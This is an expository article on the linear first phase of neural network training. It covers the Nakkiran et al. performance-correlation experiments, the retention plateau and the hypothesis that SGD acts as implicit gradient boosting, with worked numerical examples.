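# How neural networks learn functions of increasing complexity: the linear first phase, residual fitting and the gradient boosting hypothesis

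## Linear classifiers, residuals and gradient boosting

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm changes gradually until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks have billions of parameters and can represent very intricate functions. Early in training, though, they often behave much like a linear classifier, one of the simplest models in statistics. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that a linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's first gains. One explanation is that training resembles gradient boosting, an older method that builds a predictor as a sum of simple models, each of which corrects the errors of the sum before it. Rival explanations are that a network learns everything at once but at different speeds,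 or that the order in which it learns comes from the statistics of the data.

### Classifiers, losses and gradient descent

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a category, for example a photograph to "animal" or "object". With two categories, most classifiers compute a score $F(x)$ from the input $x$ and then decide by its sign. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

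$$F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

In a linear classifier, each input moves the score by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other inputs are, so the classifier can't capture a label that depends only on how the inputs combine. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. Neither input alone carries any information about the label, and Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, show that every linear function has zero correlation with it.

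Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function (commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear model.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical targets, a common choice is the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(y-F)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer and $F$ is the model's output, or score. For labels of +1 and −1, one option is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-2yF})$, which is close to zero when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude, and keeps growing as the score moves in the wrong direction.

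Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss by many small parameter changes. At each step it draws a random batch of examples, works out in which direction the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in that direction. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, write the step as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\gamma_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i)\, g_{it}$$

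Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $f_\theta$ the network, $B_t$ the batch and $\gamma_t$ the learning rate. Each example contributes the product of $\nabla_\theta f$, the sensitivity of its prediction to each parameter, and $g$, the sensitivity of its loss to the prediction. For squared loss, $g$ is the prediction minus the label, so an example that the network predicts exactly contributes nothing.

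### Why fitting the examples is not enough

Take four examples with inputs $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ and targets $y = 0, 1, 4, 9$. The curve $x^2$ passes through all of them. So does

$$x^2 + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

for any value of $c$, because the added product is zero at each of the four inputs. At $x = 4$ the product equals 24, so the prediction there is 16 if $c = 0$, 40 if $c = 1$ and −224 if $c = -10$. The training loss is zero in every case and gives no reason to pick one curve over another. This polynomial has five coefficients and only four examples to pin them down. Networks with more parameters than examples (overparameterized networks) are in the same position on a vastly larger scale.

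The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the generalization gap, the usual measure of overfitting, as the difference between a model's fit on the training data and its fit on test data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed how large this gap can be by training standard networks on random labels instead of the true ones. The networks still fit the training set easily, but their test error was no better than chance, even though the same architecture, size and optimizer work well on real labels.

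Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomizing the training labels. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another, while accuracy stayed near chance. With the true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and unseen images, and the networks fit the labels faster. Extrapolating to very large datasets, Attri and Guth estimated that a network needs about 10 passes over the data to reach 95% training accuracy on true labels, and about 35 on random ones.

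Bad solutions exist, and SGD can reach them when the data allow no better one. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that good performance on real data must depend on the training algorithm and its starting point. The algorithm's contribution is fully understood in one simple case. Theodosis shows that, for a linear model with more weights than examples, SGD starting from zero converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss does not penalize large weights. This result applies to the polynomial above, which is linear in its five coefficients. With small enough steps, SGD from zero would settle at $c \approx -0.057$ and predict about 14.6 at $x = 4$. If the true function is $x^2$, the correct value is 16, so this prediction is wrong but much closer than −224.

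Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. A very flexible model generalizes well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. Adding a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$ builds that preference into an ordinary polynomial, because it penalizes high powers of $x$ more than low ones. With $\gamma = 10$, the lowest-penalty curve through the four points predicts about 15.5 at $x = 4$. The penalty explicitly imposes the preference that SGD produced as a side effect. Wilson argues persuasively that overparameterization is not a paradox, but leaves open how a network trained by plain SGD, with no such penalty, acquires its preference for simple solutions.

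### Residuals

The residual is the part of the target that the current model still gets wrong. For squared loss it is the label minus the prediction. On the same four points, the straight line with the smallest squared error is $3x - 1$:

| $x$ | Target $y$ | Line $3x-1$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The best constant prediction, 3.5, has a total squared error of 49. The line reduces that to 4, so a linear model removes most of the error even though the target is a curve. The next model fits the residuals, which are 1, −1, −1, 1. A second straight line would not reduce the error, because the best line through these residuals is zero everywhere. A parabola, $x^2 - 3x + 1$, fits them exactly, and the sum of the two models is $x^2$.

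The $-3x$ in the correction cancels the $3x$ in the line, so the finished function has no linear term. The line is still one of the two functions in the sum, and the final predictions still rise with $x$ much as the line does, but it is not visible in the final coefficients. Claims that a network "keeps" or "forgets" an early function therefore depend heavily on whether one checks the coefficients, the components of the sum or the predictions.

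### Gradient boosting

Boosting grew out of work in learning theory in the late 1980s on whether many models, each only slightly better than guessing, can be combined into one accurate model. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, recast the idea as gradient descent on the predictions themselves. The method computes how each prediction $F(x_i)$ should change to lower the loss, rather than how parameters should change. These changes are defined only at the training examples, so a simple model, the weak learner, has to extend them to other inputs.

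1. Start from the constant prediction with the lowest total loss. For squared loss this is the average target.
2. For each example, compute the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction.
3. Fit a weak learner to these numbers by least squares.
4. Find the multiple of the weak learner that lowers the original loss the most.
5. Add a fraction of that multiple to the current sum. Friedman's default fraction, the learning rate, was 0.1.
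6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

For squared loss, the negative gradient is the residual. For the logistic loss, it is $2y/(1+e^{2yF})$, which serves as the residual. Its magnitude is about 0.005 for an example with a score of magnitude 3 and the right sign, and about 1.995 if the sign is wrong. With either loss, each new learner is fitted mainly to the errors that remain in the current sum.

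The weak learner is usually a small decision tree, which applies a few yes-or-no tests to the input and returns a constant for each combination of results. The smallest useful tree has one test and two leaves. On the four points, boosting starts from a constant prediction of 3.5, which leaves residuals of −3.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 5.5. The best two-leaf tree separates $x = 3$ from the rest and returns 5.5 there and about −1.83 elsewhere. Adding the tree's full output to the prediction would cut the squared error from 49 to 8.7 in one round, while adding a tenth of it would cut the error only to 41.3.

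Smaller steps require more rounds of boosting but usually lead to a lower error. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 noisy examples and trees of 11 leaves, full steps reached their best result after 15 rounds, with an error 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction. With a learning rate of 0.125, the best result came after 146 rounds, and the error was 0.32 times that of the best constant. Friedman could not explain why the improvement was so large.

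Boosting is stagewise, in Friedman's term, meaning that it never readjusts earlier learners when it adds new ones. This matters for any comparison with neural networks. Later learners can still make the prediction at a given point worse. With full steps on the four points, the first tree predicts $x = 3$ exactly, and the second raises that prediction to about 10.2 even though it lowers the total error.

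Boosting also normally keeps the class of weak learners fixed. Round 500 draws on the same small trees as round 1, and complexity grows only because the sum has more terms. The class limits how far it can grow. A sum of linear functions is linear, so boosting with linear learners can only produce a linear model. A sum of two-leaf trees can approximate any curve in a single input, but it cannot represent the product of two inputs, since each tree looks at only one of them. In general, a tree with $J$ leaves can model interactions among at most $J - 1$ inputs, and adding more trees of the same size does not raise that limit. When Friedman varied the tree size over 100 random targets, the error was on average 23.2% above that of the best size for two-leaf trees, and 2.2% above it for 11-leaf trees. Under the implicit boosting hypothesis about neural networks, unlike in standard boosting, the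 corrections themselves come from progressively richer classes of function.

### What "complex" means

"Richer" needs a yardstick, and there are several. Nakkiran and colleagues deliberately did not propose a general one.

Polynomial degree is the most familiar measure of complexity. A line has degree 1 and a parabola has degree 2. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates a network by a polynomial along the straight path between two data points. The network's "effective degree" is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, each multiplied by the degree of its term, averaged over many such paths. Across 27 training configurations of an image network, effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the size of the weights did.

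Frequency measures how rapidly a function varies, and is computed by writing the function as a sum of waves and averaging their frequencies, weighted by the size of each wave. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the function down. Its ideal form, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the function. No one can compute that in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) add the bits for the model to the bits for the labels given the model, and predict that a network will settle on the solution with the smallest total. A longer but more accurate model has the smaller total only when there are enough examples for the bits it saves on the labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. This predicts how the solution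 depends on the amount of data, but not, by itself, what a network learns first during a single run.

Depth, the number of layers, is another common but unreliable measure of complexity. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks compute with random weights, before any training. Complexity stayed low as layers were added to ReLU networks, but it rose dramatically with some other nonlinear functions, such as tanh.

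The choice of simplicity measure can matter a great deal, even though frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility were closely related in the same random networks. One example extends the earlier product of two inputs to the product of an unknown subset of $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1. This function has a short description, since $d$ bits are enough to name the subset, but its degree equals the number of inputs in the subset. Theodosis proves that gradient-based training needs a number of steps exponential in $d$ to learn such functions, although small networks can represent them. A short description is therefore not enough to make a function simple in the sense that SGD favours. The accounts of training order also use different measures. Spectral bias is a claim about frequency, distributional simplicity bias ranks the statistics of the data, and the linear phase needs only the division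 between linear and nonlinear.

### Boosting by design and by accident

In *Sequential Training of Neural Networks with Gradient Boosting*, Emami and Martínez-Muñoz (2019) explicitly train a network by boosting. They add one neuron or a few at a time, fit each addition to the residuals of the network so far, and keep the earlier neurons fixed. In ordinary training, SGD changes all the parameters at every step, and a later step can undo an earlier one. But SGD's steps also depend on the residuals, and Jeffares and colleagues found that, for small steps, a network's training and gradient boosting have the same mathematical form. This raises the question of whether ordinary training implicitly does something like boosting.

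## The 2019 experiments: a linear classifier explains the first gains

For training to resemble boosting, a network has to learn a simple function first and then build on it. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found some evidence for the first step in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass over the training data) from 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples consistently right or consistently wrong. When random noise replaced the inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than expected by chance. They conjectured that the easy examples fit simple patterns, which a network reliably learns within the first epoch.

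They also estimated the complexity of the learned functions by counting the examples for which a small change to the input flips the predicted class. A higher count means that the boundaries between classes are denser around the data. Networks trained on noise had far more of these examples than networks trained on real data. Neither experiment showed what the simple patterns were.

Two years later, Nakkiran and colleagues argued that in tasks with two classes, the first pattern a network learns is close to a linear classifier. (The NeurIPS conference proceedings list Dimitris Kalimeris first, so some later work cites the paper as Kalimeris et al.) The paper's meta-review described SGD's tendency towards nearly linear models as already "folklore knowledge", and praised the paper for making it precise.

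### Measuring how much one classifier explains

Two classifiers can agree on most examples without one explaining the other. If each is right 90% of the time on a two-class task, they agree on at least 80% of the examples, however differently they work. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured how much information about the correct label the classifiers share.

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. If a label takes one of its two values with probability $q$, its entropy is

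$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is 1 bit when both values are equally likely. The mutual information between a prediction $F$ and the label $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $F$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|F)$$

With balanced labels and errors spread evenly over both classes, guessing gives 0 bits, 80% accuracy gives 0.278 bits and perfect accuracy gives 1 bit. Now let $L$ be the prediction of a simpler classifier. The conditional mutual information is the further reduction that $F$ brings for someone who already knows $L$:

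$$I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) - H(Y|F,L)$$

Performance correlation is the difference between the two:

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

If $F$ adds nothing to $L$, the second term is zero and $L$ explains all of $F$'s performance. Dividing $\mu_Y(F;L)$ by $I(F;Y)$ gives the share of $F$'s performance that $L$ explains.

Suppose the labels are balanced and $L$ is right 80% of the time. The three versions of $F$ below are each right 74% of the time, so each provides 0.173 bits of information about the label, but they relate to $L$ in different ways.

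| How $F$ relates to $L$ | Agreement with $L$ | Bits explained by $L$ | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ is $L$ with 10% of its answers flipped at random | 90% | 0.173 | 100% |
| $F$ errs independently of $L$ | 64% | 0.061 | 35% |
| $F$ is right wherever $L$ is wrong | 54% | −0.094 | −54% |

In the first row, the flips are unrelated to the label, so $F$ gives no information about the label beyond what $L$ already gives. The ordinary mutual information between the two predictions, $I(F;L)$, does not show this. It is 0.531 bits out of a possible 1, which suggests that $L$ accounts for only about half of $F$. Nakkiran and colleagues chose their measure because noise in a network's answers lowers its agreement with $L$ but does not mean that the network has learned anything beyond $L$.

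The second row shows that two classifiers with nothing in common except being fairly accurate still overlap by 35%, because both are informative about the same label. A share of 35% is therefore not evidence of a connection.

The third row addresses an objection from a reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues. The reviewer imagined a network that first learns exactly the examples the linear classifier gets wrong, and asked whether the measure would fail to distinguish it from one that learns the same things as the linear classifier. The measure does distinguish them. The two classifiers in that row are never wrong together, so their predictions jointly give more information about the label than the sum of what each gives alone, and the performance correlation falls below zero. (The measure does treat the exact opposite of $L$ as fully explained by $L$, but that classifier would be right only 20%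 of the time.) The reviewer later accepted the measure. However, a negative "amount explained" has no natural interpretation. Nakkiran and colleagues note that negative values do not arise under weak conditions that hold in practice, such as both classifiers having significant accuracy, but the accuracies of 74% and 80% in this row are evidently not enough to rule them out.

### Four tasks and one way of training

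The experiments covered four two-class tasks:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: is the digit between 0 and 4, or between 5 and 9?
- CIFAR-10, animals against objects: four animal classes (bird, cat, dog, horse) against the four classes of vehicle.
- CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five: airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer against dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- A synthetic task with 100 random inputs, whose label is the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle + \sin\langle w',x\rangle$. The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the second is the sine of a different weighted sum, in a direction at right angles to the first.

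The accuracy of the best linear classifier varies greatly between tasks. It reaches about 87% on the digits, 80% on the synthetic task, 75% on animals against objects, and 58% on the arbitrary split of CIFAR-10, which puts automobiles and trucks in different classes.

For the images, Nakkiran and colleagues used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect the same local pattern anywhere. It had four convolutional layers of 32 filters each, followed by two ordinary layers of 2,000 neurons. For the synthetic task, they used a network with two layers of 256 neurons. They trained with plain SGD from standard random starting weights, with no penalty on large weights or anything else added to favour simple solutions, and repeated each experiment 10 times. They used a small learning rate, 0.001 for the images and 0.01 for the synthetic task, to make the early phase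 easier to see.

At each stage of training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the network's predictions on the test set with those of a linear classifier. With two classes, there are only eight combinations of network prediction, linear prediction and label, and their frequencies are enough to calculate every quantity above. The researchers used two classes partly for this reason and partly because linear classifiers are then the obvious candidate for the simplest models. They also mention preliminary results that support the same conclusion with more classes, but the published evidence covers only two.

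In three of the tasks there is a single best linear classifier, so $L$ was a linear model trained on the same data as the network. When CIFAR-10 is split into its first and last five classes, many linear classifiers do about equally well, and the one a network resembles may depend on its starting weights. For this task, the researchers found the step at which the network matched the best linear accuracy, then trained a linear model to reproduce the network's answers at that step on the training images. They used this model as $L$.

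Picking $L$ to fit the network makes agreement more likely, so this task is a weaker test than the others. It is still a test, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a linear classifier with one weight for each cannot reproduce an arbitrary labelling of tens of thousands of images. The comparison also used test images, which were not used to fit $L$. Nakkiran and colleagues call it "highly non-trivial" that any linear classifier accounts for most of the network's performance.

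### The linear phase

Let $F_t$ be the network's prediction after $t$ steps, and let $T_0$ be the first step at which the network has as much information about the label as $L$ does. The steps up to $T_0$ are the linear phase. The first claim is that throughout this phase

$$\mu_Y(F_t;L) \approx I(F_t;Y)$$

so that $L$ explains nearly everything the network has learned about the label. The network's equality with $L$ at the end of the phase is true by definition. The substance lies in the route: a flexible network could have reached the same accuracy by learning part of the linear rule and part of something else.

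In all four tasks the two curves rose together during the first phase. As a control, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced $L$ with a "null model", an artificial classifier that returns the correct label with some fixed probability and a random answer otherwise. They set the probability so that the null model was as informative about the label as $L$. The shares explained at step $T_0$ were:

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Linear classifier | Null model |
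|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the appendix. For the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, the main text gives 0.80, compared with 0.31 for the null model, while the appendix gives 0.74 and 0.02. The appendix is almost certainly right. If two independent classifiers are each correct 58% of the time, one explains only about 3% of the other's performance, so a null model could not have reached 0.31 on that task.

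The null model's share rises with accuracy, so the evidence from MNIST is the weakest of the four. At 87% accuracy, unrelated classifiers already overlap by half. The gap is widest for the arbitrary split of CIFAR-10, but $L$ was fitted to the network on that task, which gave it an advantage.

These numbers leave 20% to 26% of the network's information unexplained, so "almost all" is generous. If two classifiers are each right 75% of the time and err equally often on both classes, a share of 0.80 means that they agree on about 85% of the examples and have 70% of their mistakes in common. However, $T_0$ is the end of the linear phase and therefore the least favourable point at which to measure. In notes from a seminar taught by Boaz Barak, a co-author of the 2019 paper, Theodosis writes that the curves separate only very near the point where the linear classifier reaches its limit.

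A bigger worry is that the null model used as a control makes its mistakes at random, unlike real classifiers. Some images are easy or hard for almost any method, so two classifiers trained on the same data will tend to share mistakes even if neither is linear. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks of different architectures start by learning the same examples, though this pattern disappeared on some synthetic data. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measured difficulty by the number of layers a network needs before its answer is effectively settled, and this measure was also consistent across architectures and random starting points.

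The same ambiguity affects the work closest to the 2019 paper. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, Mangalam and Prabhu (2019) divided test examples into those that a fully trained older kind of model classified correctly and those it got wrong, and tracked a deep network's accuracy on both groups during training. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and networks of up to 121 layers. The ratio of accuracy on the first group to accuracy on the second started at 1, as expected with random weights. It rose to a sharp peak, sometimes in less than a fifth of an epoch, then fell slowly as the network learned the harder group. If the network had learned both groups at once, with one easier than the other, the ratio would have risen steadily without a peak.

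The older models in that study were random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector machines with a kernel that lets them draw curved boundaries. Neither is linear, so deep networks first learn what a shallow model can learn, even if that model is non-linear. To show that the first phase is specifically linear, one would want a non-linear control with the same accuracy as $L$, trained on the same data. Nakkiran and colleagues do not report one, and the null model is not a substitute.

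The synthetic task comes closest to filling the gap, because the linear and non-linear parts of its label are known. The two terms have the same sign half the time, and then both predict the label correctly. When their signs differ, exactly one does. Their accuracies therefore add up to 150%, and since the linear term alone is right about 80% of the time, the sine term alone is right about 70% of the time. The network could have gained a good deal by learning the sine term first, but a linear classifier explained 74% of what it had learned by $T_0$. Because the linear term was also the better predictor, this experiment can't separate a preference for linear functions from a preference for whatever predicts best. *Position* (2026) raises a similar doubt about simplicity bias in general: networks may favour patterns that occur often in the data, and in natural data these may happen to be the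 simple ones.

### A linear explanation without a linear boundary

These results do not imply that the network computes a linear function early in training. Performance correlation depends only on the predictions for inputs that occur in the data, and only on the part of those predictions that is informative about the label. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore claim only that there is a linear classifier whose correct predictions largely coincide with the network's.

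A small network in the 2019 experiments illustrates the difference. It was trained on data that lie close to a line, with labels from a linear rule and 10% of them corrupted. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, but the boundary between the classes was strongly curved outside the region of the training data. The network's behaviour there affects neither its test accuracy nor the performance correlation. Proofs that early training is nearly linear need extra assumptions because they make a stronger claim, about the function itself.

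One reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues questioned its novelty, arguing that work on spectral bias had already shown networks fitting low frequencies before high ones, and that this implied a nearly linear model at the start. After Nakkiran and colleagues replied, the reviewer withdrew the claim that such work strictly explains the new observations, but still doubted that they were very new. The reviewer was right to withdraw the claim. A wave with a long period is close to a straight line only over a short stretch, so a low-frequency function can bend enough over the range of the data that no linear classifier matches it.

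### The retention plateau

After $T_0$ the network goes on improving, and $L$ can't account for the further gains. The second claim concerns what happens to the part that $L$ did explain. In the experiments, $\mu_Y(F_t;L)$ levelled off near $I(L;Y)$, the information that $L$ itself has about the label, and stayed there while the network went on to fit its training set. This is the retention plateau. By the symmetry of the definition,

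$$\mu_Y(F_t;L) = I(L;Y) - I(L;Y|F_t)$$

so a plateau at $I(L;Y)$ means that the last term is close to zero. Someone who knows the network's prediction would learn almost nothing more about the label from $L$. If the network had forgotten what it first learned, $L$ would have become useful again and the curve would have fallen.

The plateau is strong evidence of retention only while the network still makes many mistakes. A perfect classifier leaves nothing for any other classifier to add about the label, so by this measure it "retains" every $L$, including ones it never resembled. The effect appears well before the network is perfect. If an unrelated classifier is right 80% of the time, a network with 74% accuracy already contains 22% of that classifier's information about the label. The figure rises to 62% at 90% accuracy and 96% at 99%. A comparison with the null model would help here too,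 but Nakkiran and colleagues report it only at $T_0$.

The plateau also describes only the network's predictions. Boosting keeps each early learner as a separate term in a sum, but a network could preserve the correct answers of its linear phase while changing how it computes them. Performance correlation would not reveal that change.

Mangalam and Prabhu found that, even after hundreds of epochs, deep networks were more accurate on examples that a shallow model classified correctly than on the others. Yet on every dataset except MNIST, the trained network misclassified some examples that the much weaker shallow model got right. Their counts do not distinguish examples that the network learned and later lost from examples that it never learned. A network can therefore keep nearly all of a simple model's information about the label and still misclassify some examples that the simple model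 gets right.

### From linear models to a sequence of functions

Two phases, linear and then everything else, would be a thin basis for a comparison with boosting, which adds learners over many rounds. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the pattern repeats. Their Conjecture 1 holds that there are increasingly complex functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$, with predictions $G_1, G_2, \dots$, and increasing times $T_1, T_2, \dots$ such that

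$$\mu_Y(F_t;G_i) \approx \begin{cases} I(F_t;Y) & \text{for } t \le T_i \\ I(G_i;Y) & \text{for } t > T_i \end{cases}$$

Up to time $T_i$, the function $g_i$ explains everything the network has learned. After that, the network learns things $g_i$ does not explain, but keeps what the two had in common. The researchers expected the phases to overlap somewhat in practice.

To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet to distinguish the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input. The network reached over 90% accuracy, compared with 58% for a linear classifier. The simpler functions were convolutional networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers. The researchers trained each of these to reproduce the finished ResNet's answers, then measured how much of the ResNet's performance it explained at every stage of the ResNet's training.

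All three curves began close to the ResNet's own, and then levelled off one after another, the shallowest network first. The shares explained at the moment when the ResNet matched each simpler network were:

| Simpler model | Share explained | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-layer network | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 4-layer network | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 6-layer network | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The phases for 4 and 6 layers were less distinct than those for 2 layers or for a linear model. In the table, the margin over the null model also shrinks, from 0.48 to 0.41 to 0.32. Nakkiran and colleagues offer two reasons. Training a larger model on the ResNet's answers may not find the version that best explains the ResNet. The number of layers may also be an imperfect measure of simplicity, which fits the later finding that depth by itself is a poor indicator of how complex a network's function is.

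Some of the late overlap arises by construction, because the simpler networks learned from the finished ResNet and so resemble it as it was at the end of training. The experiment also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so it isn't strictly a test of plain SGD.

The main difficulty is that the conjecture doesn't specify the functions. It only requires that they exist and are "increasingly complex" under some measure, which may depend on the data, the network and even the starting weights. This is very easy to satisfy. For example, the functions could be copies of the network saved at successive points during training, $g_1, g_2, \dots$. If the network never loses information it had about the label, each copy explains all of the network's performance up to the moment it was saved, and the network retains what that copy had learned. Both halves of the conjecture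 then hold if "complexity" just means the order of learning. The conjecture makes a real prediction only if the complexity measure is chosen in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledged the problem and listed the right measure of complexity among their open questions. Researchers have since proposed several measures but have not agreed on one. Besides frequency, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists sensitivity to input changes and the number of flat pieces in a ReLU network's function, and notes that these measures are not equivalent. The effective degree proposed by Zhang and colleagues tracks generalization throughout training as well as at the end, which is one property the conjecture needs.

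### Theorem 1

The 2019 paper proves one result about retention, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ input coordinates, all but two of which are zero. The first coordinate is the signal, which equals $y$ with probability $1-p$ and $-y$ with probability $p$. The other non-zero coordinate is a 1 placed at random among the remaining $d-1$ positions, independently of the label.

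The training set has far fewer than $\sqrt{d}$ examples, which means well under a thousand when there are a million coordinates. Two training examples then almost never share a random position, so a linear classifier can memorize the training labels by using each position to identify its example. A classifier that relied only on these positions would fit the training set perfectly but could only guess on new examples, whose positions did not appear in training. The best possible accuracy on new data is $1-p$, which the first coordinate alone achieves.

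Theorem 1 states that when SGD is run on the squared loss, accuracy on the training set approaches 100% and accuracy on new data approaches $1-p$ as the number of steps grows, with high probability. The starting weight on the signal must not be too negative, and the starting weight on every tag must be smaller in absolute value than $1-2p$ by some fixed margin.

The proof uses the fact that each SGD step in a linear model changes the weights by a multiple of an input, so the weight on a tag that appears in no training example never changes. The weight on the signal converges to about $1-2p$ from any allowed starting value. On a new example, the signal contributes about $1-2p$ in the direction of the first coordinate, and the tag contributes its starting weight, which is too small to reverse the sign.

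With $p = 0.1$ and all weights starting at zero, the signal's weight ends up near 0.8. Each training example needs a score of 1 in the direction of its label. When the signal is correct, it contributes 0.8 and the tag's weight contributes the other 0.2. When the signal is wrong, it contributes −0.8, so the tag's weight must contribute 1.8. The model memorizes every corrupted label this way, but it stores the corrections in weights that new examples almost never use. On new data, its predictions follow the signal and are right 90% of the time.

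The theorem shows how overfitting can leave a function learned early intact, but only in a narrow setting. The model is linear throughout, so it never moves from linear to non-linear learning, and the theorem does not explain why a linear function would come first. The data also separate the signal from the parts of the input used for memorization far more cleanly than photographs do. A reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues called the theorem "only a toy example" and noted that the paper gave no intuitive explanation of why its main observations occur. The researchers list why they occur as the first question for future work.

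The starting weights matter in real networks too. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional data with 10% of the labels corrupted, using two starting points that each had 88% accuracy on the training set. They reached the first by running SGD for 100 steps from random weights, and the second by training on the original data plus extra points with random labels. Further training from the second point fitted the training set but did not improve accuracy on new data. Continued training can therefore preserve a bad function as well as a good one, and preserving the early function helps only because training from random weights usually finds a good one early. Another reviewer asked for the main measurements to be repeated with bad starting points, other optimizers and unusual parameterizations, to find out what the effect requires.

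### A later measurement with polynomials

A more recent experiment tests the linear phase without using performance correlation. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the linear and quadratic functions that best approximate a given network, and applies them to snapshots of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, saved as it learned to classify MNIST digits. The error of the linear approximation measures how far the network's whole output is from linear, including the part that doesn't affect accuracy, so this method comes closer than the 2019 one to testing whether the function itself is simple.

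The error of the linear approximation began rising sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and continued to do so until about step 4,000. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* interprets this as a "quadratic phase", in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of inputs. The timing fits the 2019 account, in which the network behaves almost linearly at first and then departs from linearity. The quadratic interpretation also specifies the form of the next stage, which the comparison with 2-, 4- and 6-layer networks could not do.

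It is not an exact replication, because it used a variant of AdamW, which adapts each parameter's step size, and a penalty on large weights, whereas the 2019 experiments used plain SGD and no penalty. Measured by the fraction of the output's variance that the linear approximation misses, the network became more linear during the first few hundred steps, as if training were first removing noise from the random starting weights. This initial phase disappeared when the measure was the difference between the class probabilities predicted by the network and by the approximation. The later rise in the approximation's error appeared under both measures.

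## The case for reading training as implicit gradient boosting

The 2019 experiments describe the order in which a network learns but do not explain what produces it. Gradient boosting is an obvious candidate because each of its learners builds on the ones before.

Implicit boosting would also help explain why large networks overfit less than their size suggests. *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression* (Allerbo, 2023) describes how boosting with learners that become more flexible each round produces a predictor only as complex as the data require. The early, simple learners capture the simple relations in the data. If those relations account for everything, the residuals are zero and the later, more flexible learners have nothing to fit.

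### Three claims and who makes them

The implicit boosting hypothesis bundles three claims, which need separate evidence:

- (a) The residual claim: a network's prediction is a running sum of corrections, and the current residual drives each of them.
- (b) The weak-learner claim: each correction comes from a limited class of functions.
- (c) The growth claim: the classes grow richer as training goes on, and later corrections do not undo earlier ones.

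These claims rarely appear together. Conjecture 1 of the 2019 paper covers much of the growth claim but does not mention residuals or weak learners, so the boosting interpretation came from elsewhere. Jeffares and colleagues argue only for the residual claim. Allerbo describes all three properties, but in a method designed to have them. In *Deep Gradient Boosting*, Bilal (2019) called SGD "an extreme case" of a boosting procedure, but that claim is about single steps, not their order. Sun and Chatain (2022) make the boldest claim about ordinary networks. In *Do Neural Networks Generalize from Self-Averaging Sub-classifiers in the Same Way*, they say that deep networks learn a series of boosted classifiers, and they propose that this is the series the 2019 conjecture left unspecified.

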